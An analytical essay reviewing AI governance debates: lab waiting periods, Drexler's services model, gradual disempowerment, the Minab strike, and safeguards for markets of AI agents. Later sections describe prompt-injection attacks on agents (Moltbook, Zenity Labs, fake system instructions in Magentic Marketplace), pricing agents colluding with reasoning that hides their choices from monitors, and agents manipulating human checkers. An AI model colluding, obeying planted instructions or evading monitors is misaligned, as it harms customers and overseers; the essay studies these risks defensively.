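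Amodei has also proposed a lasting rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The gain is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay is still more than twice as long as the wait, presumably because the rule applies again every time a company trains a new model. Similarly, in the case of the supervised and automated firms, a lasting cut in growth had more effect than removing half of the firms once.

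Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement. Amodei seems more confident that action within the United States could be enough. If Lifland is right, an agreement would need to include Chinese companies, because one among American companies alone would leave most of the competitive pressure in place.

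Antitrust law might be an obstacle even to that smaller agreement. In 2021, Critch named it as a reason his imaginary boards might never reach a bargain. A company that fears breaking the law has a reason to avoid even discussing a joint pause with its competitors. It can still pause alone, but it has the most to lose by doing so.

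## Whether competition removes humans from decisions

A company can pause only while people still decide what it does next. In Critch's Production Web scenario, competition takes those decisions away from one board after another. Drexler had argued two years earlier, in a chapter on AI research and another on strategy, that competition would leave the most important decisions to people.

### Research with people outside the loop

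Chapter 24 addresses the worry that developers will remove people from AI research to speed it up, and make it less safe as a result. Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. They *participate* when they carry out a step of the research, *guide* it when they set objectives and judge results, and *monitor* it when they watch for danger, for example by checking what new components can do. Only participation slows the research. If software designs and tests training algorithms overnight, a supervisor can read the results in the morning and change the objective without delaying the work.

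He limits the argument to basic research, which produces algorithms and tools and need not affect the outside world directly. He does not discuss applications, which do affect it, in the chapter, except to note that many will call for extensive human involvement.

That boundary has become harder to draw because laboratories now use each new model in their own research. Such a model is both a product of the research loop and an agent with access to the company's computers. Monitoring also gets harder as the loop speeds up, since at ten times the old pace, a weekly review covers what used to be ten weeks of work. Anthropic deliberately builds a delay into the loop by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research, which suggests that its managers don't think monitoring from outside is enough.

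### Why leaders would keep strategic choices

In chapter 27, Drexler concedes that computers react faster than people in missile defense and share trading, and that anyone who insists on a human decision there may lose. He calls such actions tactical. For strategic decisions, he thinks competition gives "little incentive" to hand over control.

His main reason is that strategic plans last a long time, so their quality matters more than the speed of choosing them. If the hospital's board spends two weeks choosing a five-year plan, the delay is less than 1% of the plan's duration.

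Good advice also provides most of the benefit of a better decision-maker. An AI that could choose an excellent plan could instead propose several. Suppose it would have picked a plan worth 100, and it shows the board that plan and two others worth 97 and 95. The board can lose at most 5 by choosing for itself, and it may know something about the city that makes one of the others better.

Leaders also like to keep their authority. Drexler argues that delegating higher-level decisions to AI brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, so he expects senior people to stay in charge unless someone forces them out.

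In his view, emergencies don't change this much. A leader in a hurry can scan a menu of good options and make a gut choice, or approve in advance a strategy that allows for fast reactions. His example is American nuclear strategy, which provides for an immediate counterstrike but which planners have revised over decades. But the example also shows that people can decide slowly and still lose control at the critical moment. The leaders in Critch's flash war had plenty of time to choose their threats, but they gave up the chance to reconsider once an alarm went off.

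People also decide less than they seem to when they always choose from the first list of options an AI service gives them. Suppose a planning service considers 1,000 plans and shows the board three. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), of which the board supplies only 1.6 (log₂ 3), so by this measure the service has done 84% of the choosing. The measure ignores how much the remaining plans differ, and the board has more influence than the figure suggests if it can reject the list or ask a rival service for another.

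Small decisions can also add up to a strategic one. Suppose the rostering service moves midwives elsewhere on quiet nights, and the purchasing service stops restocking a maternity ward that now treats fewer patients. Each decision is tactical and sensible. After two years the ward has hardly any staff or patients. The board still makes the strategic decision to close it, but the earlier decisions have left the board little choice.

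### When a delay becomes decisive

McCluskey's *Drexler on AI Risk* tests Drexler's view with the example of curing cancer. An AI told to cure cancer and left unsupervised might come back with a solution that people would hate, such as freezing the patients. Drexler wants people to divide the project into narrower goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that this would delay the cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months", but expected most people to accept the delay for the sake of safety. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would push people strongly toward an unsupervised agent, but he found this one "close enough to be unsettling".

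Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by a month would lead to about 800,000 deaths. If human checks caused such a delay, the pressure to drop them would come from patients and their families as much as from rival companies.

Delays from human checks also matter more as AI gets faster. Suppose a company's drug project alternates between AI work and a human check that takes two days. If each stage of AI work lasts 90 days, the checks make the project about 2% longer. If AI later does the same work in one day, the checks triple the project's length. The company could reduce the delay to about 2% again by checking only every ninetieth stage, but then each check would have to cover ninety times as much work.

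A slower project loses decisively only if coming second is worth little. The first company to patent a drug may take most of the market, but a hospital that fills its vacancies a week late keeps nearly all its patients. A delay also gives rivals no advantage if they all face the same one, and Drexler points out that law and institutional rules already require human oversight of much medical research.

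McCluskey suggested treating it as a "fire alarm" if developers ever had to give AI systems broad, open-ended goals to compete. That would be a clear sign of high risk and of something wrong with the services model. This test would not detect a company that kept its AI's goals narrow but stopped checking the results.

### Institutions that need people

Drexler's argument also assumes that people who keep their authority will keep their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence while formally keeping their authority.

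Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But these systems have also always needed people to run them, and the researchers think this influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that didn't need people.

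Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for more than a century. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, less of the money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. The shift can begin before AI can do the work. Students who expect AI to read scans won't spend ten years learning radiology, and hospitals will then need the AI because they can't find radiologists.

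Cultural ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be, but AI systems that write, recommend and read could weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an emotionally volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

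Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work arguing that this need pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can do to its people. That limit could disappear if AI systems replaced them.

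### How each system can weaken the others

People who hear the argument often expect one system to rescue another. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, compares this to a shell game. When asked about lost wages, people say the state will redistribute income. When asked why the state would keep doing so, they point to democratic culture, and when asked about culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems are coming to depend less on people at the same time.

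Government help can even make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies can meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

This could happen at the city's hospital without anyone breaking a rule. At first the hospital employs 2,000 people, who pay local taxes, vote in city elections and can strike. Ten years later it employs 100, and one AI supplier runs nearly everything and pays much of the city's tax. The board still approves the strategy every year, as chapter 27 recommends. One year it dislikes all the supplier's plans and wants to reject them. But nobody on the staff could run the hospital without the supplier, and the city council doesn't want to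 lose the tax revenue. So the board approves one of the plans, even though it has kept all its formal powers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. This distinction is important because people often delegate work while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules or the person in charge. A hospital board that has delegated its work, for example, may be able to reverse that decision only if it could still find 300 nurses to hire next year.

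*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI systems. Similarly, a patient under anesthetic doesn't control the surgeon but can still get the operation she chose, because other people can hold the surgeon to account. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, that accountability weakens.

### Owners, presidents and kings

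*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems own nothing, all income from capital goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Honest superintelligent advisers would warn them that they were about to lose power, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement.

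On this view, gradual disempowerment either depends on misaligned AI or ends with a few humans holding power. The author guesses that well-aligned AI leaving every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The author also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since an aligned system could be less selfish and more competent than the officials it replaced.

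One of the paper's authors answered in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, but today's king can do neither. The author added that an AI system in a government department will serve the department, whatever the elected politician at its head may want. David Duvenaud, another of the authors, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

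Another commenter thought the royal example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings did not lose power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, opponents drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way peacefully after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and surrender in the rest. This is a good objection to the comparison with kings. The aristocrats fit the gradual scenario much better, because a new source of wealth that they did not own reduced their importance. But other people took their place, as the critic of the paper would expect.

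The two sides also disagreed about whether human owners would rely more heavily on the state once they lived on investments. The paper's author wrote that they would. The critic asked how they could, since property already depends completely on the state. It does, but today's state also depends on the people whose property it protects, and the state's dependence on them would change.

The critic tried to build the strongest case for the theory. People might come to prefer AI that flatters them, treat warnings as attacks from political enemies, and compete by using systems that keep more than 99% of the value for their own purposes. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still less likely than a takeover by AI that seeks power. It could happen without anyone seizing control if leaders stopped asking for honest advice. This is a gap in Drexler's argument about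 menus, because a leader who wants flattery may never look at the excellent options available.

### Whether people would go along with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios leave out social resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading all of them make the problem worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively than the machine-breakers did.

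Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. These institutional differences might slow the process in one place and speed it up in another, which makes it less plausible that it would happen the same way worldwide. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI. This break could come before the technology and might even prevent it.

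The objection is strongest for the early stages. The writers could win concessions because the studios still needed them. A strike by people whose work nobody needs has no such force, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' revolts often had only short-lived effects. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance and AI police could stop protests before they threaten a government. So the success of resistance may depend on whether it comes before people lose their bargaining power. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

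### Using AI and obeying it

Surveys by Gallup and the Census Bureau show that AI use is spreading, but they don't measure how many decisions people have given up to it. An office worker who has AI tidy up an email counts the same as one who lets it choose whom to hire. According to Gallup, the share of US employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, though only 8% used it daily. The Census Bureau found that the share of US firms using AI rose from under 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. Use has kept spreading since.

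In programming, the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much decision-making engineers have delegated. In October 2024, Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was writing about 90% of the company's code. Engineers who read the code, decide what the program should do and often reject what they get have delegated typing and much of the design. Engineers who accept whatever passes the tests have delegated more, even if AI writes the same share of the code.

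Experiments suggest that people can be poor at checking AI output. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to about 46%. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters judge job applications with AI help, and found that those with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one.

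Some of this inattention makes economic sense. Suppose it costs the hospital $10 to check a billing decision and $500 to fix a mistake. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check that catches every mistake saves $50 on average, well above its cost. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check saves $5 on average, less than its cost. The hospital then has a good reason to stop checking even if it has no competitors. This calculation fails when a few of the remaining mistakes are far more expensive than the rest. A reviewer who has approved the last thousand decisions is unlikely to spot those mistakes.

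Competition can also change decisions while people remain formally involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and the humans on them mostly defer to the AI, then work signed by humans may reflect human values less and less.

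Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measurements than the number of users, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For the hospital, useful measurements would include how often the board rejects a recommendation and whether anything changes when it does.

### The strike on Minab

The war in Iran is a much more serious case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. It can also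 identify the unit best placed to strike a target and propose how to attack and which weapons to use.

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ. Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed old data that people had entered into the system. According to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

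A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to AI. According to a summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg's findings came from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Amodei, whose company's model reportedly ran inside Maven, said that "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA.

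These accounts are compatible, since the software may have worked as designed on bad data and a person approved the target without looking closely. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike to American attacks in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The US military could make such mistakes without Maven. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI changes the conditions in which people judge what they see.

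The clearest change is the pace. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Having a person check each target for an hour would take about 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 analysts. That is a modest number for a country at war, though real checks may take longer than an hour. The attackers also chose when to start, and buildings don't move, so analysts could have checked this one at any time in the previous seven years.

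Speed in battle therefore can't fully explain the failure. Drexler was right that a commander often has time to review a list of fixed targets without losing any advantage, but he was too confident that people with the time and authority for such a review would carry it out. The Pentagon still had a human approve strikes, but it had cut the staff who could have made that approval a meaningful check.

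Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This is a sensible response to the failure to read a note, since software can search old files far faster than an analyst can. It also means a person who approves a target may be relying on one AI system to check what another proposed.

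The decision to go to war remained with the president, as one would expect from chapter 27. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether hitting more of them wins a war. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If so, Maven influenced the strategy by making one kind of war look easy, but leaders still chose it. Voters also still had a say, and O'Connor reports that even Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections.

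## Rules and market designs proposed for many interacting AI systems

A market of AI services needs rules that work from day to day. Hanson, Critch and Christiano would each start with different rules, because they see different dangers in such a market.

### Smaller firms, less competitive pressure or better training

Hanson's advice is for people who fear that the firms providing AI services will become too large. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he tells them to remove the causes of size that have little to do with efficiency, and he names four:

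- Companies form patent pools, in which members share their patents and outsiders have to pay or stay away.
- Regulation has fixed costs. A $1 million audit takes half the revenue of a firm that earns $2 million, but a thousandth of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion.
- Governments tax and regulate trade between firms but not the same work inside a firm.
- New network industries lack common-carrier rules, which require a company such as a railroad to serve every customer on the same terms.

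The tax alone could reverse the hospital's earlier choice of two separate systems for $165,000 a month over a single system for $170,000. If one supplier provides both separate systems but buys one of them from another firm for $80,000, a 10% tax on trade between firms adds $8,000 and raises the total to $173,000. The single system is then cheaper, although it works no better than before.

Most of these reforms would do little about foundation models, which are large mainly because training is expensive. A common-carrier rule might do more. It would let one company keep the large model but require it to sell access to rival service builders on the same terms it gives its own products.

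Critch is more concerned with the competitive pressure on firms than with their size. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes two kinds of remedy and calls both arguably necessary. One gives every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside or killing them. The other reduces competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduces more cooperative ways for agents to deal with one another. He says more work is needed to determine what level is tolerable in a given industry.

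Christiano gives priority to intent alignment, which matters for any set of rules because someone has to enforce them. In his 2021 story, people install cameras to catch fraud, but misaligned machines run most of them. Rules for AI markets will also rely on AI to watch for violations, and that AI has to be aligned with the goal of reporting them.

### Competing private regulators

Critch endorses a proposal that Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made in 2019, now usually called *regulatory markets*. A government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete on price and quality. Critch likes the idea because competition could help regulation keep pace with technology that many companies develop at once, and he sees it as a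 robust process that would protect people.

The danger is that companies will hire whichever regulator is most lenient. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $5 million a year in fees, and its license is worth $40 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a one in eight chance each year of noticing it and revoking the license.

The government could probably do this for billing errors, which are frequent and easy to count. It would have much more trouble with a fault like the one in the hospital's shared model, which had a 95% chance of staying hidden for fifty years, so a lenient regulator and a strict one would have the same record for most of that time.

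### General capability that nobody notices

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services model as a precedent for their idea of a patchwork of agents whose abilities are general only in combination. Unlike Drexler, they treat such a network as a hazard, because developers test agents one at a time and might not notice what they can do together.

The change could be gradual, as agents acquire skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a better program for dividing up work. It might not need a central coordinator, because agents could find one another and buy the skills they lack. People could be part of the patchwork too. If the hospital's services set all the goals and hired nurses by the hour for tasks that require hands, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as generally intelligent in a weaker sense.

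They suggest several signs to look for:

- The network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields.
- The hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete are getting harder quickly.
- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into stable, closely connected groups, which the researchers call "intelligence cores".

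The first sign is that a network can solve problems none of its members could solve alone. Any hospital shows this to some extent, because no surgeon can also run the laboratory and the pharmacy. So the breadth of the network's abilities and the speed at which they grow are more informative. Comparing the network with its single members also becomes less useful as models improve. A network of agents that can each do nearly everything might solve few problems that its best member couldn't, and still be more dangerous than a network of specialists.

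All four signs concern what a network can do, not whether it pursues goals of its own. Drexler would regard a broadly capable network as a success if people still chose its goals, so the signs don't provide the test for agent-like behavior that his report lacks.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards. The hospital examples are illustrations.

| Layer | Main measures | Example at the hospital |
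|---|---|---|
| Market design | Insulation, taxes on side effects, identities tied to legal owners, bonds, automatic pauses | A supplier deposits a bond before its service can order opioids |
| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, restricted access | The board can stop the rostering service and every program it has started |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of the whole market, human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for tracing failures | An auditor can see which services regularly favor one another |
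| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | An insurer charges more for services that nobody has certified |

A bond makes it possible to fine a supplier, which the board could not do to its claims agent. If a supplier gains $10,000 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in five, a $50,000 bond is just enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. The supplier's owner loses the money, so the bond works even if financial losses do not affect the AI's behavior, provided the owner can control the AI.

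The proposed taxes make agents pay for the trouble they cause others. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive summaries makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so Tomašev and colleagues would charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for something new. They also consider a tiny tax on every message between agents. At one cent per message, asking 20 suppliers for a price would cost 20 cents, while probing them with a million messages would cost $10,000.

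If each layer misses a tenth of dangerous events and the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But the agents, the AI judges that decide whether a supplier forfeits its bond, and the AI monitors may all run on the same foundation model, so they could miss the same events, like the hospital's identical critics.

### Whether an insulated market could be useful

The most ambitious safeguard, proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, is to have agents trade in an environment insulated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' code, payments and messages before these had any effect outside.

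Completely insulating the market would make it nearly worthless, because its economic value comes from affecting the real world. But any channel that allows this could also let something dangerous out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and prefer a "permeable sandbox", in which operators define and monitor every channel. They also warn that a very capable system might manipulate the human checkers or overwhelm them with work.

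Suppose the hospital's services take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If only the most unusual 2% need approval, the checks take ten hours. But the hospital then depends on the rule used to identify unusual actions, and an influence-seeking service would try to make its own actions look routine.

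How useful an insulated market remains depends on what has to leave it. Agents could compete inside it to prove theorems and release only finished proofs, which a simple program can check. They could also compete to design next month's roster. The board would then approve one roster instead of thousands of shifts, much as in Drexler's separation of planning from execution. Insulation works much less well for a service that orders blood during an emergency, because most of that service's value lies in acting at once.

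An insulated market could therefore be valuable for research and planning, but it would exclude much of what companies want agents to do. Even planning would affect the economy outside the market, and no gateway can prevent this, because the board will carry out the plan it approves.

Incoming text is also a risk because it can contain hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They also describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then took orders from the attacker's program over Telegram.

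Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who can impose such controls. One organization can govern all the agents it runs itself. Several organizations that share a marketplace can bind one another by contract and build common infrastructure. The open internet has no central authority, so it is safest to assume that other agents can't be trusted. Reid and colleagues also interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents across business functions. That leaves some time to settle the rules before companies depend on a market that has none.

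### How AI agents behave in experimental markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers valued a fully satisfied request at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with both features gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant without music loses $10.

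Some models came close to the best possible result when they received only the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which won 60–100% of the time, while the third rarely won. Restaurants in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from cooking better. But when the leading models saw several restaurants in a list, they had almost no preference for the one at the top. A market operator might therefore solve much of the problem by collecting offers for a minute and presenting them together. This fits Critch's view that changing the rules can be easier than changing every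 agent.

Some models were also easy to deceive. Restaurants could invent a Michelin listing or write a description that looked like a system instruction to choose them. These fake instructions often diverted all payments when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures are out of date.

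*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examines AI agents in an older experiment, the double auction, in which both buyers and sellers announce prices. Human traders usually end up near the price at which supply equals demand, but AI agents did so less reliably. Market rules designed for people may therefore not work as well for AI.

### Collusion and how to stop it

Sellers' agents can also distort prices by learning not to compete. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews experiments in which sellers in a double auction colluded much more when they could message one another. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

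Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but some comes from real markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations, which found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

To reduce collusion among LLM pricing agents, a regulator could change the agents' instructions, make them expect to pay damages, or bring in another competitor. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) sets out to compare these approaches. Other experiments suggest that instructions alone are a weak remedy and that new competitors may not help.

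Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied pairs of AI firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Such firms can raise prices without an agreement if each leaves some products to the other. They ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules. Half of the markets with no rules against collusion had severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

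The third set of rules came with enforcement. A public document listed what firms could do, the penalties for breaking the rules, and how to return to good standing. One program searched the market's results for evidence of collusion, and another applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent record. Neither program changed the firms' decisions directly. Severe collusion fell to about five of the 90 markets (5.6%).

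The earlier pricing game, in which each supplier gained 2 a round from colluding, suggests why penalties matter. If a regulator catches 40% of collusive rounds, the fine must be at least 5 to cancel that gain, whereas a ban without enforcement imposes no fine. However, these markets had only two firms, and the researchers knew what kind of collusion to look for.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in replacing the firms. Each of five markets had two sellers running on GPT-6-Luna. The competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.93. In three markets, both sellers settled between about $1.70 and $2.32, and in the other two they stayed above the monopoly price.

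The researchers then continued each of the three colluding markets for ten more periods, either with the same two firms or with one or both replaced. Prices were in the collusive range in all 30 periods when both firms remained, in 9 when one was new, and in 1 when both were. But ending the collusion raised prices, because new firms started near the highest price they were allowed to charge.

The original firms had taken 13 to 23 periods to start colluding, so ten periods may be too few for a newcomer to learn to undercut. Even so, the pilot gives reason to doubt that new entrants using the same kind of AI will automatically restore competition. Market rules can also remove the pressure to lower prices. In another market in the same paper, each seller could sell only one lot an hour, so none gained by undercutting the others.

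Monitors can't rely on AI agents' written reasoning to detect collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a comparison in which the most collusive model openly stated that it intended to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not faithfully explain its choices. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price. Monitoring has to include prices, and should preferably be done by someone other than the sellers, who profit from the collusion.

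### When one remedy undermines another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. It also names seven conditions behind these failures. They include selection pressures, which are Critch's main concern, and agency that emerges from a group, which Drexler listed among the risks of his own model. The others are unequal information, network effects, unstable dynamics, difficulty in making binding commitments, and weak security between agents.

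Drexler would limit communication between AI systems to prevent collusion, but systems that communicate less misunderstand one another more. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. Standard message forms help with both collusion and misunderstanding because they leave less room for private messages and vague requests. But they don't guarantee understanding. In an example from Reid and colleagues' report, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier reads the same form as 18 crates for 3 July.

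Hanson's reforms could also make Critch's problem worse, because having more firms usually strengthens competition, and it makes agreements harder to reach. If each developer would independently accept a safety agreement with 90% probability, the chance that all of them accept is 81% with two developers and 35% with ten. But ten developers with different models are less likely to fail together, and no single one can dictate terms to the hospital. Smaller firms therefore help least when safety depends on all of them slowing down.

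Safety standards favor large suppliers because they add fixed costs, a problem Hanson complains about. If certification costs $1 million a year, a supplier with ten hospitals has to charge each an extra $100,000, while one with a thousand has to charge only $1,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest lighter disclosure rules for small companies, but a small company can run a dangerous agent. Bonds also favor large suppliers, because a start-up may not have $50,000 to deposit. Standards could also push every supplier toward the same few approved models, which would make correlated failure more likely.

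Without standards, however, safer agents may lose to cheaper ones. Suppose a safe service costs 14 to provide and is worth 16 to a hospital, while an unsafe one costs 10 and is worth 11. If hospitals can't tell them apart and half of the services are safe, they will pay at most the average value, 13.5. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe service, so safe suppliers leave and only unsafe ones remain. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let suppliers charge more. Sold at cost, a safe service would leave the hospital with a gain of 2 and an unsafe one with a gain of 1, so a certificate would bring the safe suppliers back if it cost less than 1.

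A certificate works less well when the harm falls on other people. The hospital will pay extra for a service that protects its patients but perhaps not for one that protects the next city's power grid. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that rules for shared resources such as water have to bind everyone, because an organization that tells its agents to take less soon loses out to others that take more. In a simulation they cite, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted shared fisheries and pastures quickly, although sustainable use was possible.

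The proposals also differ on secrecy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules and penalties in advance. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise stay just below the limit. A market could publish the penalties and keep the detection methods secret, as tax authorities do. But if an unexplained alarm shuts down a company's agent, the company will have trouble showing that the alarm was wrong.

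Someone also has to operate the registry of identities, the permanent record and the emergency stop. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. Whoever controlled the registry could bar the AI services a hospital uses from the market in seconds, even if thousands of independent firms supplied them. Dividing the registry among several operators would reduce that danger, but an agent that one operator banned could then try to register with another.
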